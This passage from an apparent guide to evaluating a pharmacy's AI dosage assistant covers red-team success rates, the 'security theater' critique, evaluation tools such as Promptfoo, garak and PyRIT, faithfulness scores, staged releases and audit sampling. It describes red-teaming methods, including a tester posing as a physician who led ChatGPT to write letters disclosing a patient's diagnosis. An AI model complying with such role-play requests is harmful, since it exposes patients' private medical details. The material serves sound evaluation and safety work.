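| Deliveries, opening hours and the rest | 0% | 0 | 0 | 896,400 | 0 |
| Total | | 200 | 40 (20%) | 1,000,000 | 1,000 (0.1%) |

Within each row, the assistant is equally reliable for testers and customers. The 200-fold difference arises only because four-fifths of the testers' conversations are about products that share an ingredient, compared with fewer than 1 in 250 of the customers' conversations.

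Reweighting can't reliably turn the 20% back into 0.1%. It works when staff pick questions at random within each kind, but a red-teamer chooses each message after reading the previous reply. Testers also share their discoveries with each other, as customers don't. If testers learn that the assistant gives a wrong dose half the time when they mention the second product late in the conversation, their success rate could rise to 40% without any change in the assistant.

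The success rate also depends on how many times the tester tries. An approach that works in 1% of attempts has about a 40% chance of working at least once in 50 attempts. A researcher can report either figure as the "attack success rate", the usual name for the share of attacks that work.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests the testers choose from, and what resources and information they have. Two rates are comparable if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each rate estimates its probability accurately.

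A red team's definition of success can change the reported rate severalfold. At Stanford, 20.1% of responses were inappropriate, but only 71 of those 303 responses posed a safety risk under the organisers' definition. Counting only safety risks would have given a rate of 4.7%.

Suppose testers' attacks on the pharmacy's application succeed 20% of the time in spring and 8% in autumn. The repairs may explain the drop, but the autumn testers may also have had less time or known less about medicines. To compare the two versions fairly, the same testers could try both in random order, with equal time on each and without knowing which is which. Replaying the spring conversations on the new version would take less effort, but it would show only whether the old attacks still work.

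A modest red-team success rate doesn't prove that ordinary use is safer, because red-teaming doesn't always produce the worst results. Two individual applications in NIST's ARIA pilot are enough to show this. The pilot gave applications a risk score out of 10, where higher is worse, though the scores are not failure rates. One television application scored 3.55 under red-teaming and 4.29 with ordinary users. The users' own ratings explain the gap, since the experts who read the dialogues scored red-teaming slightly worse, at 3.75 compared with 3.58. One meal planner did much worse on the eight scripted prompts (6.30) than with red-teamers (3.39).

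#### Close relatives of a repaired failure

A fix can lower the rate at which testers cause failures much more than the rate at which customers encounter them. When the Stanford testers asked ChatGPT directly, it answered that leaving a patient's medical details in a public place was wrong. But when a tester playing a physician asked for a letter containing a diagnosis to leave in the lobby of the patient's workplace, ChatGPT wrote it. It also complied when the tester asked for a message to a receptionist or the patient's best friend instead. A developer that blocked only letters left in lobbies would have fixed the reported failure but not the other two.

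Suppose the 40 wrong doses that the pharmacy's testers reported all involve four pairs of products, and the staff add a warning to the system prompt for each pair. All 40 conversations now pass, but the 900 wrong doses that customers received involve 30 pairs, and the four pairs with warnings account for only 300 of them. Customers still receive 600 wrong doses from products that share an ingredient and 100 from other dosage questions, so the failure rate has fallen from 0.1% to 0.07%. A rule that compares the active ingredients of every product the customer mentions would cover all 30 pairs, and the testers should check it with pairs they did not report.

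### The "security theater" criticism

Feffer and colleagues studied six red-teaming exercises, most of them run by AI companies, on systems such as GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Bing Chat. They also surveyed 104 research papers. They found no agreement about what red-teaming should cover, who should do it or what a company should publish afterwards. All six exercises uncovered harmful behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Only three published specific examples.

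Feffer and colleagues conclude that treating red-teaming as an answer to every safety worry "verges on security theater", a visible precaution that reassures people without protecting them much. They warn that the exercise could become a stamp of approval. If nobody says in advance which harms the testers will look for, or what finding would delay a release, a company can announce that it has red-teamed its product whatever the testers found.

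No exercise stopped a release, but that alone doesn't show whether companies acted on the findings, because a company that finds a fault, repairs it and then launches has used red-teaming properly. The public reports often said too little for an outsider to tell whether repairs had worked. Feffer and colleagues add that a company's own staff may never recommend blocking a release because of their conflicting interests, while outside testers who would recommend it often have no power to block one.

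Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may red-team effectively in private, and they found that each of the six exercises revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They offer a bank of questions for testers to answer before, during and after an exercise. They also ask for reports that state, at a minimum, what resources the exercise used, whether it met the goals set beforehand, what the company did about the findings and how else it evaluated the system.

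Balazadeh and colleagues answered the question bank for their own workshop and published their answers, along with the failing prompts and the attempts to reproduce them. This makes their workshop much easier to assess than the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied. However, a team can answer the questions without setting a threshold for acceptable risk. Balazadeh and colleagues wrote that the threshold depended on the clinical workflow, and they planned to judge the workshop by the number and severity of the failures it uncovered. That is reasonable for research, but a pharmacy that gave the same answers would still have no rule for deciding whether to launch.

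Later papers have mostly accepted the criticism and suggested ways to improve red-teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) repeats the concern that some exercises are done for show, and points to "violet teaming", which combines finding faults with fixing them. *Reality Check* (2025) proposes mixing experts with members of the public and letting testers learn from what the others discover. This should help them find more faults, though it makes the success rate even harder to interpret.

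The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research questioning whether red-teaming gives reproducible results, and notes that results vary with the team, its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools. It also cites earlier work showing that red teams often miss faults, particularly when they have limited access or resources. NIST has continued to develop its evaluations, which combine scripted tests, red-teaming and ordinary use, and published a planning manual for them on 18 September 2026.

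The pharmacy can answer much of the criticism by writing a launch rule before testing starts. For example, the managers could postpone the launch if any major failure recurs in ten reruns after the repair. They would then publish the rule along with the number of testers and hours, the threats that nobody had time to test, the failures by severity, and the result of each rerun. Readers could check whether the managers had followed the rule, and would see that 200 conversations with six pairs of testers had left most of the pharmacy's medicines untested.

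## Open-source evaluation tools

Free, open-source tools, whose code anyone may read and change, can do much of the routine work of regression testing and red-teaming. The pharmacy's staff can download one and connect it to the assistant. Most of these tools have a dataset of test cases, a runner that sends each case to the application, graders that judge the replies, and a report.

### One test case from start to finish

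Promptfoo is a test runner that reads its instructions from a text file. Its *Test Case Configuration* explains that a case can hold variables, automatic checks called assertions, and labels for sorting the results. The staff could use it to store the case of the parent whose four-year-old has already had a cold remedy containing the same painkiller. The variables would be the parent's messages, and the labels might be "child" and "shared ingredient".

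The runner puts the variables into a request and sends it. The staff should connect the runner to the assistant itself, because calling the rented model directly skips the retrieval and the filters. They also set this case to run ten times, because it is one of the pharmacy's 30 most dangerous.

Three assertions then check each reply. A short program compares any dose with the pharmacists' table, an LLM judge decides whether the reply warns against combining the two products, and a timer checks that the reply arrived within ten seconds. Promptfoo also lets users set a pass mark for the assertions' combined score, which would be dangerous here. If the three checks count equally and the pass mark is 0.6, a reply that arrives on time with the right dose but no warning scores 0.67 and passes.

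Finally, the report shows which cases failed. According to Promptfoo's *Command line*, the program ends with an error code if the pass rate falls below a threshold, 100% by default. The pharmacy's release software can read that code and block the new version.

### Who makes the tools

| Tool | Maintainer | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs | Evaluating models and agents |
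| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Testing and red-teaming applications |
| DeepEval | Confident AI | Testing applications from Python code |
| Ragas | Vibrant Labs | Scoring applications that retrieve documents |
| garak | NVIDIA | Scanning for known weaknesses |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Building automated red-team exercises |
| Opik | Comet | Recording and scoring an application's activity |

*Inspect* comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most advanced models. It lists over 200 ready-made evaluations of abilities such as coding and reasoning. Few of these would help a pharmacy, but its staff could use Inspect to run their own test cases and calculate statistics on the results.

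OpenAI announced on 9 March 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo and would build the company's technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for AI agents. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo, who founded the company in 2024, report that 130,000 developers use the tool each month. They promise to keep it open source and to keep supporting models from many providers. By April, Promptfoo's code page described it as part of OpenAI. On 3 June, OpenAI announced that it was winding down its evaluation product, Evals, and recommended Promptfoo instead.

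Promptfoo, which customers use to compare models, now belongs to a company that sells them. Its licence limits the risk, since anyone may copy the code and maintain a separate version. Users can also choose which model acts as judge. The pharmacy should choose deliberately, because some models favour their own text when judging.

Ragas began under the name Exploding Gradients, and Vibrant Labs now maintains it, according to API Evangelist's *Ragas*. Ragas' *Supercharge Your LLM Application Evaluations* still lists version 0.4.3 as the latest, a release that dev.co dates to January 2026.

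#### Red-team scanners

Scanners automate part of red-teaming. garak sends prompts from a large library and uses detectors to check the replies for signs of known weaknesses. Security testers use the PyRIT toolkit to build their own automated exercises, including conversations in which one model writes each message based on the target's previous reply. Promptfoo's scanner generates test inputs from a description of the application's purpose and the kinds of harm the user selects, then runs them and produces a report.

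These tools are best at finding general security problems, such as leaks of private data, and can repeat the search after every change. None of them can detect a wrong dose unless the pharmacy adds a check for one. Promptfoo may generate its scanner's tests on remote servers unless the staff turn that off, so they should find out what information about the assistant they would be sending.

Promptfoo lets the user choose how many tests to generate for each kind of harm. Five tests that elicit no harm are weak evidence that the application resists even Promptfoo's own attacks. If the tests are independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attacks' success rate is 45%. Like human red-teaming, these tests don't measure how often customers would elicit the harm.

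#### Tools that record and score activity

Some tools record a trace of each request, including the message, the retrieved passages, the tool calls and the reply. Graders can then score the trace without running the application again. Databricks documents how to apply a Ragas measure to a recorded trace with a few lines of code in MLflow, an open-source tool it started. The pharmacy could therefore use the same grader before and after launch.

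However, tools can use the same name for different measures. A May 2025 version of Datadog's *Ragas Evaluations* described a faithfulness score that divides the number of contradicting statements by the total. Ragas counts supported statements instead, so a fully supported reply scores 1 on Ragas's formula and 0 on Datadog's. Either Datadog had changed the measure or its documentation had the formula wrong. Staff who move a pass mark from one product to another should test it on a few replies first.

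### The faithfulness score

Ragas's faithfulness score is the share of a reply's statements that the retrieved text supports:

faithfulness = supported statements / all statements

Ragas first asks a language model to split the reply into short statements. It then gives the model those statements with the retrieved text, and the model decides whether the text supports each one. The score is the fraction of statements that the text supports. Ragas' *Faithfulness* gives an example in which a reply says Einstein was born in Germany on 20 March 1879, but the retrieved text gives 14 March. The text supports the country but not the date, so the score is 0.5.

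Calculating faithfulness doesn't require a correct answer for comparison. Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge* points out that a deployer can therefore score the answer to any question. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents.) But the score can't show that the application retrieved the wrong document. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) notes that an answer can be faithful to an incorrect context.

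Here are three invented replies to the parent, with the scores they would get if the model judged every statement correctly:

| Reply | Leaflet retrieved | Supported statements | Faithfulness | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give two tablets, at least four hours apart, and no more than eight a day. | Adult tablets | 3 of 3 | 1.0 | No |
| A long reply with nine correct statements, which also gives the interval as two hours instead of four. | Children's liquid | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | No |
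| This is the usual dose, and doses should be four hours apart. Your cold remedy contains the same painkiller, so call our pharmacist before giving any. | Children's liquid | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | Yes |

With a pass mark of 0.8, both dangerous replies would pass and the safe one would fail. The safe reply loses half its score because the children's leaflet doesn't list the cold remedy's ingredients or mention the pharmacy's telephone service. The long reply scores well because the formula gives a wrong interval the same weight as a sentence about storing the bottle.

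Averaging hides failures further. If 199 replies score 1.0 and one scores 0.5, the average is 0.9975, which a dashboard would probably display as 1.00. The pharmacy can still use the score to find replies that add material outside the leaflets, as long as its staff read the low-scoring replies and test retrieval separately.

### Checks against human judgement

The original evidence for the faithfulness score comes from *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), in which ChatGPT answered a question about each of 50 Wikipedia pages on recent events, once with the page and once without it. Ragas agreed with human annotators on which answer was more faithful 95% of the time, compared with 72% when ChatGPT was simply asked for a score out of ten. Splitting replies into statements clearly helped, but choosing between an answer based on the page and one written from memory is much easier than spotting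 one wrong number in a good reply. Ragas agreed with the annotators less often on whether an answer addressed the question (78%) and whether the retrieved text was focused (70%).

Later checks also found that automated scores agreed well with human ratings on tidy material. For *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts rated 50 answers to questions from public test sets. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.96 with each other and 0.83 with Ragas, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Ragas was slightly more lenient than either expert. *ragR* (2026), which rebuilds Ragas for the programming language R, compared its average scores with those of two annotators in three experiments of 30 questions each. The averages were within 0.09 of each other in ten of twelve comparisons. But in two of the experiments the annotators rated every answer fully relevant,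 so those experiments didn't test whether the tool would notice an irrelevant one.

Agreement was worse when the documents didn't contain the whole answer. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) compared Ragas with one person's labels on 20 such responses, counting any score below 1 as a sign of unsupported material. Ragas scored all 20 below 1, but the person found unsupported material in only 15, so a grader that flagged everything would have done equally well. No other cutoff separated the two groups. Ragas counted advice, sums based on figures in the text, and "I don't have that information" as unsupported. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* treats this as a limit on where the metric is suitable, since Ragas measures whether a reply stays within its documents. The limit matters for the pharmacy because it wants its assistant to admit when a leaflet doesn't answer a question.

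*Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) came closest to a deployer's situation. Brabant, who works at the telecoms company Orange, tested measures from Ragas, DeepEval, Opik and RAGChecker on an internal assistant that answers questions in French. Employees wrote 96 questions with correct answers from business documents, and two people scored each of the assistant's answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy and relevance. Their scores had a correlation of 0.85 with each other. The faithfulness and hallucination measures correlated only weakly with the human scores, which Brabant expected because those measures don't use the correct answers. METEOR, an older formula that compares the words of a reply with those of a correct answer, did surprisingly well.

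Brabant warns against reading the results as a ranking of tools, partly because 96 questions leave wide confidence intervals. The study also tested only one assistant. Hard questions get worse answers, so a measure that only detected hard questions would match the human scores fairly well. It would, however, give every version of the assistant the same score. Brabant therefore recommends testing at least two systems. The pharmacy could score its old and new assistants on the same questions and see whether the tool gives a higher score to the one the pharmacists prefer.

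That comparison can be wrong even when a tool agrees with people about individual answers. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* ranked 12 versions of a system by their Ragas scores and again by having two language models compare answers in pairs. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.36. With only 12 versions this could be chance, and both methods separated the same broad tiers, but neither ranking is a reliable guide to small improvements. The choice of judge can also change the result. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* replaced a small judge with a stronger one from the same developer. The stronger judge found many more unsupported claims in the same responses, and the comparison between the two tested models changed.

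### What the tools report about uncertainty

Inspect has the most statistical options of the tools described here, but users have to choose them carefully. Its graders typically report accuracy and a standard error, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics*. If an application passes all 300 tests, for example, the standard error is zero, and Inspect's general confidence interval function, which uses Student's t method or the bootstrap, returns an interval of zero width.

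For pass/fail results, the UK AI Security Institute recommends another of Inspect's functions, the Wilson interval, which is more reliable near 0% and 100%. If 300 tests produce no failures, the interval for the failure rate runs from 0% to about 1.3%. The upper limit is slightly higher than the pharmacy's earlier bound of 0.99%, mainly because the Wilson interval is two-sided.

Inspect can also adjust for clusters of near-copies, but it estimates the adjustment from the variation in the scores. A run with no failures has no variation, so the staff would still have to count each template as one test themselves.

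When a case runs several times, Inspect combines the results into one score, which depends heavily on the method used. If the cold-remedy case passes 90% of the time, it has a 99.999% chance of passing at least one of five runs and a 59% chance of passing all five. Inspect offers both measures, and the pharmacy needs the second. Inspect can also keep the most common result, so a case that fails two of five runs counts as a pass.

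The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* explains that by default, Inspect counts a missing answer as zero when it averages repeated runs. Missing and wrong answers then look the same in the report. The pharmacy wants to count wrong doses and unhelpful non-answers separately, so it would have to change this setting.

Promptfoo can repeat all the cases or a single one. It can also store replies and reuse them, so staff should turn storage off when they need a new reply on every run. Otherwise they could test old replies and miss a change that the developer has made since. Another option reruns only the cases that failed last time, which saves time during a repair. When the results are used as evidence for a release, though, a case with an intermittent fault may pass on the second try. Promptfoo's pages on test cases and the command line describe pass rates and thresholds, but no standard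 errors, intervals or warnings about small samples.

Other tools build uncertainty into the release decision. Microsoft's *Statistical Fields* shows a release check for its Waza tool that runs each task ten times and rejects a result if its bootstrap confidence interval is too wide. The check is useful when some runs fail, but if all ten pass, the interval has no width and the task meets the rule, even though ten passes are compatible with a 26% failure rate.

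The judge adds further uncertainty. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* describes an optional tool that uses human labels to calibrate a judge's scores, then reports a range that reflects both the limited sample and errors in the calibration. ARES, another tool for applications that retrieve documents, uses a small labelled set with prediction-powered inference, the correction method described earlier. Both need human labels from the deployer, and measuring a failure as rare as 1 in 10,000 remains difficult with either.

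### What the pharmacy still has to supply

The pharmacy has to provide the test cases, though Promptfoo can generate some from the system prompt. By default it generates three cases for each of five kinds of user. These can fill gaps in an early suite, but a model working from the prompt will tend to write questions that the prompt already covers. Even if the 15 cases were a random sample of customers' questions, passing all of them would still be consistent with a failure rate of 18%.

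The pharmacists also have to define what counts as a failure for each part of the application. Commey's proposed minimum for any application includes about 100 examples, explicit checks, a record of the prompt and model versions, and a sample of results reviewed by people. Applications that retrieve documents also need separate tests of retrieval and questions that the documents can't answer. Commey suggests, as a starting point only, that the right document should appear among the first five results about 80% of the time. At that rate, the first five results would omit the right leaflet in about 20,000 of 100,000 dosage conversations a month.

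Whichever tool runs the judge, the pharmacy needs to check it on its own conversations. OpenAI's guide to leaving Evals advises users to validate any judge they recreate in Promptfoo before relying on it to detect regressions. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), which describes a system for making release decisions, remeasures the judge's agreement with people for each new field of use. It also notes that Ragas, ARES and a similar tool, TruLens, provide scores but don't determine what those scores mean for a release.

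The managers can't simply enter their tolerance as the threshold. A tolerance of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to a pass rate of 99.99%, but one failure in a suite of 200 cases lowers the pass rate to 99.5%. The 99.99% setting therefore has the same effect as Promptfoo's default of 100%. A pass would look like evidence that the assistant had met the tolerance, but 200 cases are too few to show that.

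## Testing on live traffic after launch

After launch, the pharmacy's staff no longer have to guess what customers will ask. They have a million real conversations a month, including ones with misspelt medicine names or missing ages that a test writer might not think of. However, customers may now act on the replies, and nobody has labelled which ones are wrong. Deployers can learn from live traffic in several ways, some riskier for users than others.

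### Running a new version unseen

In a shadow run, the application sends each real message to both the current version and a new one, but the user sees only the current version's reply. Staff compare the two replies to learn whether the new version can handle real messages before any user depends on it.

*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Airbnb did this when it rebuilt its customer support assistant. The old version used one model to decide what to do and write the reply, and the new version used a separate model for each job. On about 1,000 real messages, the old version referred to invented actions in 2.14% of replies and the new version in none, though by the rule of three its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The new version scored lower for style and tone. Airbnb's fixed launch conditions included a limit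 of 1% bad responses. That limit suits common faults, but 1% of the pharmacy's conversations would be 10,000 a month.

A shadow run is realistic for only one reply at a time. If the new assistant asks for a child's age where the old one quoted a dose, the customer's next message responds to the old assistant, so staff can't see how the new conversation would have gone. Staff also have to disconnect the new assistant's tools, or it may place a duplicate order whenever a customer requests a repeat prescription.

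### Releasing to a small share of users

A canary release sends a small part of the traffic to the new version and leaves the rest on the old one. Google's *Canarying Releases* explains that test environments never match real use exactly, so some defects will get through, and an instant release exposes every user to them. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a financial company with over 100 million users, started each version of its card-delivery assistant at 1% of traffic and then raised the share.

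The pharmacy could release its assistant to 0.1% of customers for a month, then to 1%, then to 10%. If staff recognise every wrong dose, the stages work out like this:

| Share of customers | Conversations | Chance of no wrong dose if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of no wrong dose if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | Upper bound if none appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.3% |
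| 1% | 10,000 | 37% | 0.005% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.005% | Practically zero | 0.003% |

Over 10,000 conversations, an assistant whose error rate is exactly at the tolerance has a 37% chance of giving no wrong doses, and a month without any is still consistent with a rate three times the tolerance. The 1% stage is much better at exposing a bad version than at confirming that a version meets the tolerance. An assistant ten times worse than the tolerance would give about 10 wrong doses at this stage, compared with 1,000 a month after full launch.

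Reading all 10,000 conversations would take 500 hours. If ten of them contained wrong doses, the LLM judge from earlier, which catches 90% of wrong doses and wrongly flags 1% of good conversations, would flag about 109 conversations. Staff could read those in under six hours and would find about nine of the ten wrong doses.

The managers should decide in advance what would make them withdraw the new version. If they go back to the old one as soon as staff confirm four wrong doses among the flags, they have about a 1% chance of withdrawing an assistant whose error rate is at the tolerance and about a 98% chance of withdrawing one whose rate is ten times higher. If staff read the flags daily, they will usually stop the worse version before the stage is half over. Staff should also phone each affected customer as soon as they confirm a wrong dose.

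The first users need to resemble the later ones. Airbnb expanded by region and language, which limits the damage, but good results in one language may not hold in the next. When the Government Digital Service launched GOV.UK Chat without publicity, its first users happened to find it and may have asked different questions from those who came after the announcement. Choosing the first 1% at random avoids this problem.

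### Comparing two groups at random

If wrong doses rise during a staged release, the cause may be the new version or harder questions brought on by flu season. A randomised comparison, often called an A/B test, separates these explanations. The deployer randomly assigns each customer to one version and runs both versions over the same weeks, so the only systematic difference between the groups is the version they use.

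*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes tests that randomly assigned customers, rather than single conversations, to a group. If the pharmacy assigned conversations, one parent could meet both versions, and an answer from the first might change what she asks the second. The customer support tests also used the same pool of human operators for both groups, and the researchers checked that the groups had been similar before the experiment.

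Airbnb's comparison at the 5% stage had 1,346 users on the new version and 1,328 on the old. Replies offering to connect the user to a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. The rate at which users reached a person barely changed (8.56% and 8.20%), which suggests that people who needed help were still getting it. The share of users who solved their problem without staff rose by 5.1 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −2 to +12, so it's unclear whether the new version improved that share.

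Randomised comparisons need too many conversations to be much use for detecting differences in rare failures. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 1 wrong dose per 10,000 conversations from 2 per 10,000, the pharmacy would need about 235,000 conversations in each group, and somebody would have to grade them all. In *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing*, Xu, Paek and colleagues (2026) consider it too costly and slow for Pinterest to label samples for every group in every experiment, even with automatic labels.

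Deployers therefore tend to compare outcomes that are common and easy to record. Nubank asks customers how likely they are to recommend the service right after a support conversation, and its card-delivery assistant scored 37 points higher on this measure than earlier versions. Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can raise satisfaction with its assistant by passing difficult cases to people. For the pharmacy, satisfaction could even rise as the assistant gets worse, because a parent in a hurry may prefer an assistant that quotes a dose without asking the child's age.

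### Automated monitors

Monitors are automatic checks on live conversations that flag the ones staff should look at first. Langfuse (2026), a company that sells monitoring software, recommends making each check narrow and tying it to an action. For a support assistant, it chose to check whether the user curses, disagrees with the reply, asks about something outside the assistant's scope, or asks for more detail. A parent who believes a wrong dose would trigger none of these checks, so the pharmacy also needs its dosage program and its LLM judge.

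The number of flags is a poor way to detect an increase in a rare failure. If 0.1% of the pharmacy's conversations contain a wrong dose, the judge flags about 363 of the 33,000 conversations on an average day. If the rate of wrong doses doubles, it flags about 393. The daily count moves up or down by about 19 by chance alone, so the staff could easily miss the change. They would be more likely to notice it if they read 100 flags a day, which takes five hours, because they would typically find 15 wrong doses instead of 8.

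The measured rate can also rise because of errors by the labelling model. Pinterest alerts an on-call employee when the weekly change in the rate is large enough. Dobi and colleagues are suspicious of upward jumps because a labelling model's errors tend to inflate the measured rate of something rare. Before accepting that a rise is real, Pinterest relabels the same items and has policy specialists check the ones that affect the estimate most.

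### Combining the judge with random samples

Pharmacy staff who read only the flagged conversations will miss the wrong doses that the judge passes. GitHub recommends periodically sampling the cases on which a judge was confident, to look for systematic errors. If staff choose at random from both the flagged and the unflagged conversations, they can also estimate the total number of failures.

Of one month's million conversations, 1,000 contain a wrong dose, though the staff don't know this. The judge flags 10,890 conversations, made up of 900 wrong doses and 9,990 good conversations. Staff read 500 of the flagged conversations and 1,000 of the others, which takes 75 hours:

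| | Conversations | Read | Wrong doses found | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,890 | 500 | 41 | 893 | 900 |
| Not flagged | 989,110 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Each estimate is the size of the group multiplied by the share of failures found in it:

estimated wrong doses = 10,890 × 41/500 + 989,110 × 0/1,000 ≈ 890

The figure for the flagged group is fairly precise, with a 95% interval of roughly 650 to 1,200. The figure for the other group is much less precise. Finding no failures in 1,000 conversations gives an upper bound of 0.299%, so the staff can't rule out about 2,960 missed wrong doses among the group's 989,110 conversations, although the true number is 100.

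The staff can still make a decision, because even 650 wrong doses a month is far above the tolerance of 100. A random sample of 1,500 conversations from the whole month would have had a 56% chance of containing at most one wrong dose, which is too few to show that the assistant had exceeded its tolerance. The 41 examples also help the staff find out what is going wrong.

As with the offline tests, staff can narrow the uncertainty by sampling only conversations that concern doses, which make up a tenth of the total. About 98,000 of these are unflagged. If staff read 1,000 of the unflagged conversations and found no wrong dose, the upper bound on missed failures would be about 290. If they found one, it would be about 465.

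Showing that the assistant is within its tolerance takes much longer. If it improves to 50 wrong doses a month, the judge will flag about 45 of them among some 10,000 flags. The staff could read every flag and then about 52,500 of the unflagged conversations. If they found no failures in the unflagged ones, they could say with 95% confidence that the month's total was no more than 100. This would take about 3,100 hours and have about a three in four chance of success. The earlier plan, which did not use the judge, needed nearly 10,000 hours for a slightly better chance.

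The estimate is valid even if nobody knows the judge's error rates, so it is more robust than the correction formulas described earlier. Staff only need to choose conversations at random within each group and know each group's size. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) also recommends random audits with known selection probabilities, though its procedure has not yet been tested with live judges on real agents. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method with deliberately bad judges, including judges that all failed on the same 8% of cases. The estimates stayed valid because a bad judge only makes the method less efficient.

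Pinterest uses a more flexible version of the same idea. Each post's chance of entering the daily sample depends on how many people saw it and the risk score another model gives it, and the calculation reweights the sampled posts to correct for this. Every post has some chance of selection, even if the risk model rates it harmless. The pharmacy could likewise sample more conversations about children or several medicines, as long as it recorded each one's chance of selection.

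### Complaints

Staff can learn things from a complaint that no conversation log contains, such as that a child went to hospital. But the number of complaints depends on how many customers notice a failure and report it, so it may double only because the pharmacy adds a "report a problem" button.

At Pinterest, the measured share of views that go to rule-breaking content correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. Dobi and colleagues explain that people under-report many harms and some don't report content they sought out. Similarly, a customer who persuades the pharmacy's assistant to approve an extra tablet is unlikely to complain about it.

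Many other users will not suspect a mistake. When the Government Digital Service (2024) tested GOV.UK Chat, some users believed its answers could not be inaccurate because the information came from GOV.UK, and some believed they could spot any inaccuracy. Pharmacy customers may similarly trust an assistant with a pharmacist's name on it.

The pharmacy can roughly estimate how many people stay silent by checking whether any of the 41 customers whose wrong doses it found by reading had complained. If none had, the complaint rate for such failures is probably no higher than about 7%. Twenty complaints in a month would then suggest at least 280 wrong doses.

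### What the logs leave out

Live conversations avoid unrealistic inputs and give the assistant few cues that it is being tested. But the grader sees only the conversation. If a father types "he's 4" about a four-month-old baby and the assistant gives the dose for a four-year-old, the reply looks correct to a pharmacist reading the log. The log also doesn't show what the child took or what happened afterwards.

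To find these failures, someone has to contact customers. Airbnb reviews flagged conversations and follows up with users. The pharmacy could telephone a random 200 customers who asked about doses and compare the doses they gave with those the leaflet allows. Even if the calls found no errors, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.5%, but they could reveal kinds of failure that staff would never find by reading conversations.

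Privacy rules also limit what staff can read. Airbnb removes identifying details from the data it uses for monitoring and excludes users who have opted out. Nubank masks direct identifiers and sensitive financial details, restricts and audits access to its logs, and sets time limits on that access. These protections are necessary, particularly for conversations about health, but they affect what the deployer can measure:

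- If a fifth of customers opt out, 30,000 clean conversations from the others say nothing about that fifth. A wrong-dose rate of 1 in 1,000 among the people who opted out would be enough to put the pharmacy at twice its tolerance overall.
- Masking can remove the facts that a grader needs, such as a child's age or the name of a medicine.
- Once the pharmacy deletes old logs, its staff can't grade them again under a better rubric.

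A pharmacy can reduce the second problem by replacing birth dates with ages, and can report the share of conversations that nobody was allowed to read.

### When an old bound expires

A bound on the failure rate applies to the application and the questions as they were when the sample was taken, and either can change. Suppose the repaired assistant gives a wrong dose in 2% of conversations about products that share an ingredient, and in no others. In summer, 3,000 of its million monthly conversations are about such products, so it gives 60 wrong doses a month. In winter, customers buy more cold remedies, and the number of these conversations rises to 9,000. The assistant then gives 180 wrong doses a month, well over its tolerance, although nobody has changed the assistant.

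The pharmacy can watch for this by tracking how many conversations fall into each kind, which doesn't require grading. It can also keep drawing a fresh sample every week. If the model or system prompt is replaced or the leaflets are rewritten, the managers should start a new count, or at least justify how much of the earlier evidence they still rely on.

Smaller deployers may not be able to collect a large enough sample before it goes out of date. A pharmacy with 2,000 conversations a month needs 15 months to collect the 30,000 conversations without a failure that would support a tolerance of 1 in 10,000. GOV.UK Chat's app pilot received 2,670 questions in four weeks, and at that rate would have needed about 45 weeks to reach 30,000. By then, the developer may have replaced the model, and the earliest conversations would no longer reflect the current application. If the pharmacy keeps each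 version for three months, it can collect 6,000 conversations, which support a bound of 1 in 2,000 if none contains a failure.

Low volume does make it easier to check replies by hand, though. The small pharmacy could read all its conversations in 100 hours a month, and if a tenth concern doses, a pharmacist would need about 10 hours a month to approve every dosage reply before it goes out. This wouldn't give the pharmacy a tight bound on the assistant's failure rate, but it could stop most wrong doses from reaching customers. Without this review, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean a wrong dose about once every five months.

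### The risk to the first users

Some people object that testing after launch uses the first customers as test subjects, often without their knowledge. The objection is strongest when the deployer could have found the fault offline, or when withdrawing the version can't undo the harm, as when a child has already taken the wrong dose of a medicine.

In a Utah pilot, an AI system from Doctronic has processed renewals of existing prescriptions since January 2026 under an agreement with the state. Fortune (2026) reports that a doctor has to review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine before the system can handle that category alone, and that some review continues afterwards. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, a doctor still reviewed the system's decisions in the first phase, and the company plans to sample 10% of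 cases in the second.

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of these recommendations. In 97% of cases, at least one of two doctors considered the renewal appropriate. The 97% figure is generous because it requires only one doctor's approval. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, and they judged cases using information the system had gathered, so they might not have noticed a question it failed to ask. The state has started an independent review.

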